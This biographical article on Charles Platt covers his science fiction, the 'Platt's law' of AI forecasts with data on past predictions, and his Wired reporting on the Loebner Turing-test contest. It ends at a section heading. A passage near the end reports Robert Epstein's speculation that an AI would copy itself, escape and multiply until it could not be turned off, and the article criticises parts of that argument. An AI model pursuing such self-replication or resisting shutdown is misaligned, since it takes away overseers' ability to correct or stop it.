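# Charles Platt: science-fiction author, Wired writer and cryonics activist

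## From British fandom to New York: his science fiction and interviews

Charles Platt (born in London on 26 April 1945) is an American writer who has been a science-fiction novelist and editor, a magazine journalist, an author of electronics books and an organiser in cryonics. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Platt appears in the history of thought about intelligent machines mainly for his novel *The Silicon Man* (1991), which is about mind uploading, or copying the workings of a person's brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. He also reported on machine intelligence for *Wired* magazine, and other people named a remark he made about AI forecasts after him.

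He started out in the New Wave, a 1960s science-fiction movement centred on the British magazine *New Worlds* that favoured literary experiment over space adventure. By his own account, he never quite belonged to it.

### *New Worlds* and the move to New York

Platt's main subject at school was mathematics. In an interview, Astounding Worlds of Barrington Bayley's *Charles Platt* (2000), he recalled that he wrote stories in his English classes and began sending them to magazines after dropping out of college. He was also active in fandom, the network of enthusiasts who ran clubs and conventions and produced amateur magazines called fanzines. Fancyclopedia's *Charles Platt* names him as a founder of the Cambridge University Science Fiction Society. According to SF Encyclopedia's *New Wave*, a fanzine columnist used the phrase "New Wave" in January 1964 for the aspirations of young British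 writers and critics like Platt. His first story, "One of Those Days", came out almost a year later in the December 1964–January 1965 issue of *Science Fantasy*.

Platt credits the novelist Michael Moorcock with discovering him. Moorcock became editor of *New Worlds* in the spring of 1964, though Platt's first story appeared in its companion, *Science Fantasy*, which had a different editor, Kyril Bonfiglioli. Around 1966 Platt moved to London, where he lived in the same part of Notting Hill as Moorcock and Barrington Bayley, a writer whose ideas he admired for the rest of his career. When *New Worlds* changed to a larger format with better paper in July 1967, Platt became its layout designer. He had no training in design, but he created much of the magazine's collage-like look in those years. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry on *New Worlds*, Moorcock set fiction beside social comment,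 visual collage and concrete poetry to lose the image of a genre magazine.

The magazine was always short of money. Britain's largest newsagents objected to the sexual language in a serial by Norman Spinrad, and Moorcock, who was personally liable for the magazine's costs, wrote fantasy novels very quickly to pay its bills. From 1969 Moorcock left most of the editing to others. Platt edited issues 197 to 200, and issue 200, dated April 1970, was the last sent to shops.

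Platt had risen to the top of a movement whose aims he only half shared. He said in 2000 that most contributors took up Moorcock's crusade to bring literary technique into science fiction, but "I was ill-suited to it, since I had no literary background." In *Charles Platt remembers James Sallis*, Platt (2026) writes that he was really a fan of *Analog*, the American magazine that John W. Campbell edited, and did not understand most of the stories that his friend Sallis wrote for *New Worlds*. He made both statements decades after the event and, having left the movement, may well remember himself as less committed than he was. Still, the statements are consistent with each other and with the criticism he published in between.

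In the same memoir of Sallis, dated 1 February 2026, Platt writes that he visited New York in 1969 and slept on the floor of the tiny East Village apartment that Sallis shared with Christine Resnais, who gave him the courage to leave Britain. He moved in 1970, and when he later became a US citizen he legally dropped his middle name, Michael. In New York he worked as a consulting editor for Avon Books and did similar work for Condor and Franklin Watts. At Avon he reprinted two *New Worlds* anthologies that he had co-edited, one with Moorcock and one with Hilary Bailey. He also tried to get Bayley's novels into print, but recalls that he never held one post long enough to see one through to publication.

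### Four novels

The critic John Clute writes in SF Encyclopedia's *Platt, Charles* that the fiction had from the beginning an "undeviating clarity", a pulp writer's instinct for plot and "a sure inclination to offend". That inclination is strong in *Garbage World*, which Moorcock serialised in 1966 and Berkley published as a book in 1967. It is set on Kopra, an asteroid where nearby pleasure worlds have dumped their rubbish for a century, in places to a depth of more than ten miles. Only an old and failing gravity generator holds the heap together. Oliver Roach, a fastidious visitor, arrives with an official named Larkin to replace the generator. They find a town of scavengers ruled by the man with the largest hoard of junk. Larkin considers the inhabitants vermin and has his own plans for the place. Roach falls in love with one of them, and with the mud, and finds that he cannot go back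 to being clean.

Later critics have found fault with the book. Science Fiction Ruminations (2015), a review site that favours the experimental fiction of the period, gave it two out of five. It called the book a boys' adventure story with lavatory jokes and thought Brian Aldiss had handled filth better in *The Dark Light-Years* (1964). Clute says more mildly that the premise and the humour "sometimes war". Publishers reissued the book several times in the decade after it first appeared.

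The Ophelia Press, a New York imprint for erotica, published Platt's novel *The Gas*, which got other people into trouble, in 1970. In its science-fiction premise, a gas escapes by accident and drifts across southern England. According to Hachette's summary, the gas relaxes inhibitions and speeds up hormone production, and within hours people are undressing in the street. Platt then breaks every sexual taboo he can think of. Clute calls the treatment "transgressively pornographic".

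In 1980 Savoy Books of Manchester published a revised edition of *The Gas* with an introduction by the American novelist Philip José Farmer. That November the Manchester police raided Savoy's offices and all its shops in the city simultaneously. The items seized included *The Gas* and an erotic novel by Samuel R. Delany (Petley 1996, in *Savoy Scrapbook*). Science Fiction Ruminations reports that the Director of Public Prosecutions seized 3,000 copies of Platt's book, but more detailed accounts of Savoy's history describe a police operation.

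The record does not show that a British court banned *The Gas*. Anthony-Woods and Mitchell (1995), in *Black Easter*, report that the police confiscated the novel but that nobody prosecuted it. Branaghan, in *Dirty Books (11)*, agrees that the charges concerned seven other paperbacks. Savoy's David Britton went to prison over those paperbacks in 1982, serving 19 days of a 28-day sentence. Savoy had by then gone into temporary liquidation, which Petley blames on the recession and the collapse of a partner firm as well as the police. The seizure harmed the book's distribution but did not settle whether it was obscene. Platt revised the novel again for editions in 1995 and 2022.

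Platt heavily rewrote *The City Dwellers* (1970), and Macmillan published the new version in 1977 as *Twilight of the City: A Novel of the Near Future*. It follows the death of an unnamed city that closely resembles New York, in an America going from crisis to crisis. Platt had lived in New York for seven years when it came out. Clute calls the rewritten book "substantial" and thinks less of most of Platt's early fiction.

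In *Free Zone* (1988), Platt satirised science fiction itself. He packed almost every theme and device the genre had ever used into a story about urban anarchy and a dreadful threat, and included a chart to help the reader keep track. Clute found it hilarious. The book draws on Platt's wide reading; he said he had read everything when he was growing up. Between and after these books, he wrote others under pseudonyms, including a comic android thriller as Robert Clarke, prehistoric sagas as Charlotte Prentiss, and erotic novels as Aston Cantwell and Blakely St James.

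### *Dream Makers*

His interviews won him more recognition than his novels. "I wanted to know about science fiction writers," he explains in a passage quoted by LibraryThing. He wanted to know where they were, how they decided what to write, how much they earned, and who put those awful covers on their books. Berkley published *Dream Makers: The Uncommon People Who Write Science Fiction* in 1980. Its contents list on Worlds Without End opens with Isaac Asimov, Thomas M. Disch, Robert Sheckley and Kurt Vonnegut. A second volume followed in 1983, with William S. Burroughs and Arthur C. Clarke among its subjects.

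The first volume of *Dream Makers* was on sale in 1980, so Platt must have held most of its interviews earlier, probably in 1979. Kirkus Reviews' *Dream Makers Volume II* assigns 1981 and 1982 to the second volume alone. Fancyclopedia gives the usual dates of 1980 to 1982 for all the interviews and says he interviewed about forty writers. That number looks too low, since Platt counted twenty-nine subjects for the first book and Kirkus Reviews counts twenty-eight in the second.

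Platt interviewed people in person where he could, though L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, answered by post. He let his subjects talk at length, cut his own questions down to a line or so, and added descriptions of the setting and his impressions of the speaker. His 1983 profile of Rudy Rucker, a mathematician and novelist then living in Lynchburg, Virginia, shows the method well. It came too late for either volume, but *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* printed it in December 1984, and Rucker (2020) republished it in *Blast from the Past. Charles Platt's 1983 Profile of Rudy*.

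The piece opens midway through Rucker's attempt to explain his idea that the universe is a single pattern in infinite-dimensional space. Platt breaks off to describe the room, a disused upstairs office in a half-derelict building, with a steel desk, a human skull on the mantelpiece and kudzu climbing over the roof. Rucker has his bare feet on the desk. He says that remembering the pattern makes him happy, because he is then no longer shut up with his problems. Platt asks whether he has ever thought of starting a religion. He explains this seemingly flippant question to the reader by pointing out that Lynchburg is the home of Jerry Falwell's Moral Majority, the conservative Christian movement, and that the office is on Church Street. Rucker replies that he has already invented a church for one of his novels, with Einstein and Gödel as its saints.

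Platt next asks about an afterlife. Rucker does not think that individual consciousness survives death, but he offers a consolation from physics. Seen in four dimensions, he says, a person is a pattern of threads in a tapestry, and one ought to be able to accept that the pattern has a limited size. Platt does not comment on this, though he was not neutral on the subject. He said in 2000 that he had "always had a problem accepting the idea of death".

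The conversation then covers Rucker's bullied schooldays, two lost teaching jobs and the poor distribution of paperback science fiction, which stays on newsstands for only about two months. Platt offers a judgement he calls superficial, that Rucker has stayed loyal to the sixties long after everyone else gave them up, and then tests it. They drive in a 1956 Buick to a bar where the speciality is liver and onions on fried bread at $2.95, and Rucker is at home among the truck drivers. Yet he keeps office hours five days a week and goes home to a wife and three children. Platt gives Rucker the last word on this contradiction: "Apparently, staying married is an act of rebellion."

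Kirkus Reviews disliked the approach, complaining that in the second volume the authors more or less took over and that, without an editorial overview, the result was often an "undigested morass" of facts and opinions. The criticism is partly fair, since Platt does not argue with Rucker or help the reader judge whether the Hilbert-space mysticism makes sense. But he does a good deal of selecting and arranging, and the portrait depends on those choices. Clute, who can be hard on the novels, found an "attentive, surprisingly sympathetic mind" in the interviews, above all in the long piece on James Tiptree Jr, the pen name of Alice Sheldon.

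Both volumes received Hugo nominations for best non-fiction book, in 1981 and 1984, and the series won a Locus Award. Savoy published a British version of the first volume as *Who Writes Science Fiction?* (1980). Selections from the two books followed in 1986 and 2014. Hachette's ebook *Dream Makers* includes afterwords that Platt wrote in 2017. He also revised the text for a new German edition.

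### A quarrel with the genre

Platt talked to many writers and knew the New York editors socially, and he disliked what he saw of the trade. In *The Complete Patchin Review*, Platt (2019) argues that by 1980 editors had become afraid of serious or experimental work. Philip K. Dick had broken in with short novels that Ace sold two to a volume, and Disch had once imagined that he could live by writing books as serious as *Camp Concentration*. Platt doubted that either man would have found a publisher if he had started out in 1980.

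Platt responded by self-publishing *The Patchin Review*, a small magazine of criticism and polemic that ran for seven issues between June 1981 and March 1985. Each issue sold only about 1,000 copies, but Dick, Aldiss, Gregory Benford and the editor David Hartwell all wrote for it. Platt also wrote a gossip column under the name Gabby Snitch, because he thought people would buy the magazine for the gossip and then read the rest. A milder successor, *REM*, later renamed *Science Fiction Guide*, lasted until 1989.

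Platt had no taste for Moorcock's literary crusade, but he defended Disch in 1981 because he objected to timidity in publishing, whichever kind of book suffered from it. The recurring complaint in *Loose Canon*, his 2003 collection of criticism, is closer to the outlook of the *Analog* reader he says he always was. Clute describes the book's heart as a "surprisingly eloquent lament" that American science fiction had abandoned its mission, which for Platt was to tell the truth about the future and how to make it ours. On this view, a science-fiction writer owes the reader an honest account of where science and technology lead, and a story that uses the future only as scenery fails.

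Platt gave two explanations for the failure, and they are hard to reconcile. In the 2000 interview he gave a commercial one, saying that publishers chasing a wider audience had made the books easier to understand and so less intelligent, often without making much money. He blamed the films of George Lucas and the success of the editor Judy-Lynn del Rey. But when the interviewer asked whether new concepts would still appear without real science-fiction writers to invent them, Platt conceded that even without Lucas and del Rey, the older tradition might have been running out of ideas, because science had become either too hard for fiction or too obscure. If so, the editors he had attacked were managing a decline they had not caused. He left the question open, saying, "I may be wrong, we will never know."

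Platt said that many writers of his generation had really expected moon colonies and immortality drugs by 2000, and had grown impatient. He saw writing speculative non-fiction as a way to return to the real world and push for these advances, so that some might happen before he died.

Clute thinks that Platt was never a warm writer of fiction and seldom found it easy to build a story that could carry the rigour of his thinking, which is clearest in the essays. But he also calls Platt "a necessary writer" in a field short of real iconoclasts, and says that a return would be welcome. In *Charles Platt's "Marginal Transcendence" and how to wholeheartedly sell out*, a review of a two-part autobiographical essay, the critic Jason Sanford rates Platt's impact on science fiction as somewhat limited, but points out that he was involved in two important magazines, *New Worlds* and *Wired*.

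Platt has since told the story at greater length in *An Accidental Life*, a memoir in four self-published volumes (2020 to 2021). The first is subtitled *How I Failed at Almost Everything*. The last covers 1980 to 1990 and is subtitled *Farewell to Science Fiction*, although *The Silicon Man* was not published until 1991.

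## Computers, The Silicon Man and a remark about AI forecasts

Platt became interested in computers when he acquired an Ohio Scientific C4P home computer in 1979, according to Worlds Without End. He wrote software and sold it by mail order, then taught classes in BASIC, a programming language for beginners, and MS-DOS, the operating system of early IBM-compatible PCs. He later taught classes in the graphics programs Illustrator and Photoshop.

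He also wrote five computer books in the 1980s. Avon published *The Whole-Truth Home Computer Handbook* in 1984, and Gollancz published it in London that year as *Micromania*, which the writer David Langford had revised for British readers.

Two of his other books from the decade dealt with themes close to the subject of *The Silicon Man*. In *Less than Human* (1986), the comic thriller he wrote as Robert Clarke, a police officer gradually turns into a cyborg while hunting an android through New York. *When You Can Live Twice as Long, What Will You Do?* (1989) is a non-fiction book of a hundred questions for readers who might soon live much longer. In *The Silicon Man*, Platt, who later signed up for cryonics, imagined a computer as the means to a much longer life.

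### A man inside a computer

Bantam published the novel in 1991. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Silicon Man & Protektor*, it is set in Long Beach, California, in 2030, where the government is funding a project called LifeScan to create artificial intelligence for military use. The scientist Rosalind Finch and her team are secretly pursuing a much more ambitious goal, copying human minds into a computer. They have been working on this for twenty years when James Bayley, an FBI agent, hears of something illegal and investigates. The team murders him and puts him into the computer. His wife, Yumi, finds clues that his fatal car crash was staged and goes after the people responsible.

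According to a reader's review by crowcaller, people in *The Silicon Man* can live forever inside a machine but must first die in the real world. Nobody can try uploading and then go back, and no original survives to dispute the copy's claim to be the same person. Platt still explores the problem of identity, which he could easily have avoided because only one James Bayley exists at a time. Bayley has to work out who and what he now is while his wife investigates his death.

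Platt calls a person who exists as information in a computer an "infomorph". The novelist Gregory Benford praised the detail with which Platt shows "what it would really be like to live (and breathe!) in cyberspace". Mark Dery, discussing his book *Escape Velocity*, mentions Platt's infomorphs when he describes the fun side of posthumanism, the dream of leaving the body and turning barrel rolls over the landscapes of cyberspace. Dery regards all this as science fiction. The publisher's copy for *The Silicon Man* on Hoopla is darker, describing as "achingly painful" the moment when a man uploaded against his will realises that he is a cloud of electrons and will never hold his wife again.

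Bayley is worse off than an ordinary prisoner. A prisoner's body keeps working whatever the guards decide, but an infomorph exists only while the computer runs and perceives everything through it. Whoever controls the hardware therefore controls his whole world. The machine might be a form of immortality for a volunteer who trusts the operators, but Bayley did not volunteer, and the operators are the people who killed him.

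An early review of *The Silicon Man* focused on Platt's handling of power. It appeared in the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gives the Prometheus Award to science fiction about liberty. In the review, also titled *The Silicon Man*, Burns (1991) nominated the novel for the 1992 award. He liked that a reader who trusts the state could follow the plot contentedly until the last chapter, when "the tables turn". But he thought the turn came too suddenly, and he found a crucial part of the ending hard to believe because it required absolute power not to corrupt the person who held it. This is a serious objection to a novel with this premise, because if the right people can safely have total control over others' existence, Bayley's captivity is only a warning about having the wrong captors.

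Markus (2006), in *The Silicon Man*, recommended the book as a classic but found the happy ending "tacked on", the personal exchanges trite and the political slant unnecessary. The StoryGraph reviewer crowcaller gave it two stars and complained that little happens apart from Bayley's death.

Professional opinion was warmer, at least in the extracts publishers printed. Hachette's *The Silicon Man* quotes William Gibson, who coined the word "cyberspace", praising a plausible narrative that explored it "in a wholly new and very refreshing way". The *Washington Post* called it a book "where ideas drive the plot". Publishers chose these endorsements to sell the novel, and Benford had written for Platt's *Patchin Review*, but Gibson's is still notable because Platt was writing about Gibson's own subject. John Clute independently makes the same connection in SF Encyclopedia, calling the book a hard-science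 examination of what cyberpunk implies. He finds its account of becoming information chilling and at points bracing.

Sources differ on which awards *The Silicon Man* was nominated for. Risingshadow lists the John W. Campbell Memorial Award and the Prometheus Award, both for 1992, while Hachette lists the Campbell and the Philip K. Dick Award. The Prometheus nomination fits with Burns's review, which shows that libertarians took an interest in Platt. The novel's subject was also one of the causes of the Extropians, a movement of the late 1980s and 1990s that favoured life extension, uploading and unlimited technological progress, but the review does not show that Platt was a member.

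Platt published one more novel about technology under his own name, *Protektor* (1996), in which an immortal computer engineer travels to a planet where the technology is failing and treats its troubles as faults to fix. It came out six years after the "farewell" to science fiction in his memoir, and three years after the date Worlds Without End gives for his quitting the genre.

### Vinge's footnote

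AI forecasters know Platt mainly for a remark he made in private. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper given at a NASA symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than ours, after which human affairs would become unpredictable. He expected this event, which he called the Singularity, within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware had improved so steadily. He added in brackets that Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts "have been making claims like this for the last thirty years".

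Vinge's reference for this, number 19 in his list, is "Platt, Charles, Private Communication". Because he cites no published text by Platt, only Vinge's one-sentence paraphrase is available to examine. The date is also uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-safety researcher who later used the remark, places it in the 1980s but gives no source.

Vinge's paraphrase is also more limited than the "law" later derived from it. In his version, Platt observed that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. He did not say that every forecaster always picks thirty years, or that the next forecast must be wrong.

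Vinge took the point as a criticism of forecasts that give no date. A forecaster can repeat "within thirty years" forever, because the deadline moves each time. Vinge therefore gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

### Yudkowsky's use of the law

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) states the remark as a general rule that "any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years out" from the date of the forecast. Yudkowsky also guesses that Vinge, who knew of Platt's observation, chose "within thirty years" for his opening as a joke at his own expense, but says one would have to ask Vinge.

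His target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI to match human abilities. Since nobody had built one, she used biological comparisons, or "anchors", including the computing power of the human brain, the learning a person does in childhood and all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. She then projected how fast the available computation would grow as chips became cheaper, companies spent more and researchers found more efficient methods. Her forecast was the date when the available computation would reach the amount required. The median was about 2050, and the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) uses the more exact figure of 2052.

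Yudkowsky wrote his essay as a dialogue in which an imaginary Open Philanthropy gives the date and he answers with Platt's law. His answer reflects a suspicion that people can adjust a model with many uncertain inputs, without intending to deceive, until it produces a date that sounds reasonable. Alexander shared some of this unease. One of Cotra's parameters ranged over seventeen orders of magnitude, yet four of her six models gave dates within twenty years of 2050.

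Readers of the essay disagreed about how much the law contributes to its argument. It probably contributes little, because the main objection would stand even if forecasters typically put AI ten or sixty years away. Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date depends on the available computing power, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at each level of knowledge. In his view, only the growth of computing power can be plotted with any confidence. He points out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparing computation is just as uninformative, because a brain and an AI would use it in completely different ways.

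The law still bears on a narrower question, whether bias or evidence determined Cotra's choice of inputs. If earlier forecasters had usually said sixty years, her thirty would look less suspicious. The imaginary Open Philanthropy also has a good answer to this, which is that the same method, applied in earlier years, would still have pointed to about 2050. A method that keeps giving the same calendar year does not follow Platt's law, even if that year happens to be thirty years away when somebody writes up the forecast.

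### Testing it on past forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year for each forecast. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts, and the 15 forecasts that had already failed followed a similar pattern. The usual explanation is that forecasters who name such a date can claim to be working on something important without the risk of being proved wrong during their careers. But only about a third of the forecasts fell in this range, and expert forecasts often differed by fifty years.

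The peak is nearer to twenty years than thirty, though this may partly reflect how Armstrong read the statements. When a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong used its midpoint, and he had to judge whether "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. A forecast in the form Platt complained about would therefore count as fifteen years if Armstrong read it as a range.

The forecasts in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, by the research group AI Impacts, fit the law more closely. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and other unsuitable entries, added some missing forecasts and ended up with 65. It recorded the year from which each person thought human-level AI more likely than not, and the median gap between forecast and predicted year was 30 years. Others, reading only the forecasts since 1994 off its graph, have put the median at about 35. The gaps were similar for forecasts made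 before and after 2000, as they should be if the law holds, but AI Impacts cautions that most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another and so would be expected to be similar.

Even with a median of thirty years, about half the forecasts were shorter, including all six made before 1980. AI Impacts calculates that all six would fall below thirty years by chance only 1.6% of the time. This is evidence against the law as Yudkowsky states it, but not against what Vinge reported, since an enthusiast who promised AI in fifteen years was also promising it within thirty.

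Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, drew the law's line on AI Impacts' graph, and it looked like a good fit. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, objected that judging the fit by eye ignores outliers. Barnett ran a regression and agreed that the fit was poor. The fit improved when he left out all forecasts of dates after 2100, with a median of 25 years, though he admitted this cut-off was arbitrary. Alexander concluded that the average forecast date had moved forward by about a year per year since 1960, but that this was not obviously true after 1980.

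### The law in 2026

The law implies a date of about 2056 for a forecast made in 2026. The table compares two forecasts from November 2026 with older ones, including a survey of machine-learning researchers listed in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. The forecasts are not all for exactly the same event, so small differences in the number of years ahead mean little.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date | Years ahead |
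|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010 | 22 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | by 2023 | 30 |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 2001 | Computing power of a brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 22 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | Human-level AI | 2052 | 32 |
| 738 researchers (median) | 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2059 | 37 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 14 |
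| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 | 4 |

Both 2026 forecasts are much shorter than thirty years. Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and that AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked helped change his mind. Erdil is more cautious. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI more competent than any human expert will arrive through an intelligence explosion before 2029, while his opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives more than 50%. Yet Patel had titled an earlier interview with Erdil and a colleague *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

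*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's approximate median as 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November. His median thus moved from about fifty years away to ten, and matched Platt's law almost exactly for part of 2020. The law roughly fits the middle of the range of forecasts from the 1990s to the early 2020s, but it does not fit these leading forecasters in 2026.

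Cotra's report complicates the use of the law as a warning. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that her date is no longer plausible because it was too late, whereas Moravec's had been too early. She had expected the effective computation available for training to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times, mostly because researchers improved their methods far faster than she assumed. With corrected figures, a later version of the model gives 2030. Yudkowsky had joked that the rate of progress in methods was the input that could be adjusted to make the model give thirty years. He was right that this input was weak, but the error does not prove that it was adjusted to produce that answer. Cotra had said openly that she spent the least time on that part of the model, and she had relied mainly on a single study of image recognition.

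Someone who took Platt's law to mean that AI always stays thirty years away would have corrected Cotra's forecast in the wrong direction. The law gives no information about when AI will arrive, since people could go on saying "thirty years" until shortly before it did. It is more useful as a reason to ask how a forecaster arrived at a number, whether the fashionable number is four years or thirty. Vinge's response to Platt, which was to give dates, is still the practical one. His window closes in 2030, the year by which Patel expects AI to match the best human experts, so both forecasts can soon be checked.

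## Reporting on machine intelligence for Wired

Platt started writing for *Wired*, a San Francisco magazine about computers and the culture around them, with its third issue in 1993. He later became one of its three senior writers, and wrote more than thirty long features before he stopped in 2001, on subjects ranging from high-definition television to cold fusion. Two of his 1995 articles concern machine intelligence. For one he took part in a Turing test, and for the other he questioned the roboticist Hans Moravec about a future in which machines replace humanity.

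Computer journalism was a sideline for Platt. In January 1996, he responded to a suggestion that he had criticized *Takedown*, a book about the pursuit of the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to further his career. He said that his main income came from his pseudonymous prehistory novels, the first of which had 200,000 copies in print, and that he pursued computer journalism "because it pleases me". McCullagh (1996) posted the reply for him on the WELL, an early online community.

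His manner as a reporter could annoy people. In August 1994 he covered Hackers on Planet Earth (HOPE), a New York conference that Schwartau described in *Cyber Christ Bites the Big Apple*, written for the hacker magazine *Phrack*. During a panel on cryptography Platt repeatedly called out "Where's the crime?", and some hackers made the phrase his nickname. The organiser, Eric Corley, who goes by Emmanuel Goldstein, wrote a letter rebutting Platt's article and criticising his methods, and *Wired* printed part of it in February 1995. Corley also read "the edited portions" of the letter on the radio, according to the listing for 2600's programme *Off the Hook* (1995).

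### The most human human

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a computer should count as intelligent if it could pass as human in open-ended typed conversation. In 1991 Hugh Loebner, a businessman who made roll-up plastic disco floors, began paying for an annual contest based on this test. He offered $100,000 for the first program to fool ten judges during three hours of unrestricted conversation. Since no program came close, he also gave $2,000 a year to the one that seemed most human, and let each programmer choose a single topic of conversation.

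In *What's It Mean to Be Human, Anyway?* (April 1995), Platt reports on the fourth contest, held at California State University in San Marcos. He was one of five confederates, the humans whom the judges compare with the programs. The ten judges, journalists with no special knowledge of computers, sat in one room, and the confederates sat at terminals in the room next door. Programs on distant computers controlled five more terminals. Each terminal had one topic, and the judges changed places every eight minutes so that each could question all ten terminals.

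Afterwards each judge ranked the ten from most to least human and tried to draw a line between the people and the programs. The contest's director, the psychologist Robert Epstein, took the median of each contestant's ranks as its final place. He had also told the confederates that he would give a prize to the "most human human" and that one of them would be ranked the least human. This unnerved Platt, who wondered whether he could seem more human than he was and suspected that trying to would make him seem less so.

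Platt was then vice president of CryoCare, a cryonics organisation, and he chose cryonics as his topic, hoping for deep conversations about life and death. His first judge asked him to explain the difference between cryonics and cryogenics. A correct answer would not have helped him much, since a program could store one, and a passionate answer to such a dry question would have looked false. Platt concluded that he could seem only as human as the judge's questions allowed. He then reflected that irritability is a human response, so he told the judge not to ask such boring questions. Within minutes they were quarrelling. When the next judge asked about the purpose of cryonics, Platt replied that he wanted to wake up among people too highly evolved to ask stupid questions.

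The judges rated Platt the most human of all. No program convinced any judge that it was a person, but three judges mistook another confederate, Linda Tontini, for a program. Tontini was a local newspaper reporter, and Platt had expected her to win because he found her so friendly and spontaneous in person. Her topic was the Rolling Stones. When a judge asked her to complete the line "I can't get no", she jokingly gave the title of a different Stones song, and Platt worried that a judge who missed the joke would take her answer for a malfunction.

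Platt concluded that the test "obviously has its limitations", because people can come across very differently online and in person. He saw no risk "for the time being" that programs would successfully simulate humanness. He also doubted that they would cope the following year, when the contest was to drop its topic restrictions.

Tontini's result supports the first conclusion well. If three out of ten judges can mistake a lively person for a machine, then failing the test is little evidence of what a contestant is. Platt's success is weaker evidence that rudeness works, since he differed from the other confederates in topic as well as in manner. One of the programs was also curt, answering "I'm not in the mood" when asked whether cats and dogs fight over food, but it fooled nobody with this reply, which, unlike Platt's insults, had nothing to do with the question.

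### Bigger springs

Platt mentions that a Harvard researcher had publicly accused the contest of rewarding cheap tricks. The researcher was evidently Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who had served as a referee at the first contest in 1991. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) argued that limiting the topic defeated the point of the test, because Turing had chosen conversation for its ability to touch on almost anything people do. A topic also has no clear edge, since a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo may or may not be about Washington. And the limit does not make the task easier in any useful way, because a program still has to understand language to talk properly about a single subject.

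The restriction did make it easier to cheat. The 1991 winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic. It often repeated the judge's words with the pronouns changed, as the program ELIZA had in the 1960s. Judges could take its nonsensical replies for whimsy, and five of the ten classed it as human. Three judges took a human expert on Shakespeare for a computer, one of them because they thought no person would know so much about Shakespeare. Shieber admired Weintraub's ingenuity and thought he deserved to win, but did not think such a win advanced the science.

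Shieber compared the contest to an imaginary prize for human-powered flight in 1492. The first winner puts springs on his shoes, and because the next contest is only a year away, everyone else builds bigger springs. After twenty-five years the organisers announce that there has been little progress, though scientists have meanwhile learned a good deal about anatomy and the flight of birds. Shieber thought a prize helps when its purpose is clear and the goal lies just beyond current technology. He preferred an occasional award for important discoveries, whether or not they improved anyone's score in a Turing test.

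Loebner answered, Platt reports, that science is chaotic in the mathematical sense, so a small early disturbance can have very large effects later. As the first person to fund such a contest, he might turn out to be that disturbance. The four contests had cost him about $25,000, and he doubted that the same money would have made more difference in AIDS research. But this defence would justify almost any cheap and novel project, and it does not explain why a contest won by tricks should push research in a good direction. Shieber had already granted that the contest attracted publicity, but he complained that this was different from public understanding.

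The 1994 results fit Shieber's criticism only partly. The winning program discussed sex and had only about 380 possible responses. Thomas Whalen, who worked for the Canadian government, had built it to advise shy people. He never meant it to seem human and entered it on a whim. The program that came last had 3,000 stored answers. Jimmy Lin, the fifteen-year-old who wrote it, cheerfully called it "a bag of tricks". It kept telling one judge about the greenhouse effect on Venus, whatever he asked. That year, a program made for a practical purpose did better than one made of tricks, although it was also far from understanding its subject.

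Platt's doubts about programs remained justified for a long time. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that a language model had passed a Turing test with no set topic. Judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. Without the persona it did much worse. The result makes Platt's view of programs out of date but supports his suspicion of the test, since the model's manner mattered a great deal to the judges, as his own had in San Marcos.

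### Epstein's warning

In a second part of the article, Platt asked Epstein why anyone should want a machine that could pass the Turing test. Epstein hoped for digital assistants that could find, evaluate and summarise information. He said he could not properly cover 150 psychology journals even with many graduate students, but a computer that could pass an unrestricted Turing test could do it easily.

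Epstein also expected a true AI to want to copy and protect itself. Its makers would clone it for safekeeping, and because it would be valuable, copies would soon be running in many places. Then someone with a legitimate copy would alter it slightly, and it would escape. He thought it could easily multiply a millionfold on a network with ten times the bandwidth of the one in 1995, with hardly anyone noticing, and there would be "no way to turn them off". He compared the result to an alien intelligence landing on Earth and announcing that it is going to live with us. When Platt asked whether the danger bothered him, Epstein said that some people find danger in what they do not understand, and "I just find a challenge."

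Epstein gave a poor reason for thinking the programs unstoppable, that they would move through wires at close to the speed of light. All network traffic does that, and people can still shut down the computers at either end. The number of copies is a better reason, since somebody would have to find every one. Epstein did not explain why an AI would want to replicate. Shieber had already criticised him for overselling the subject, quoting an earlier article in which Epstein asked whether people would have the right to turn off a computer that passed the test. By 1995 Epstein doubted that people would be able to turn off such a computer.

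### Moravec's four generations

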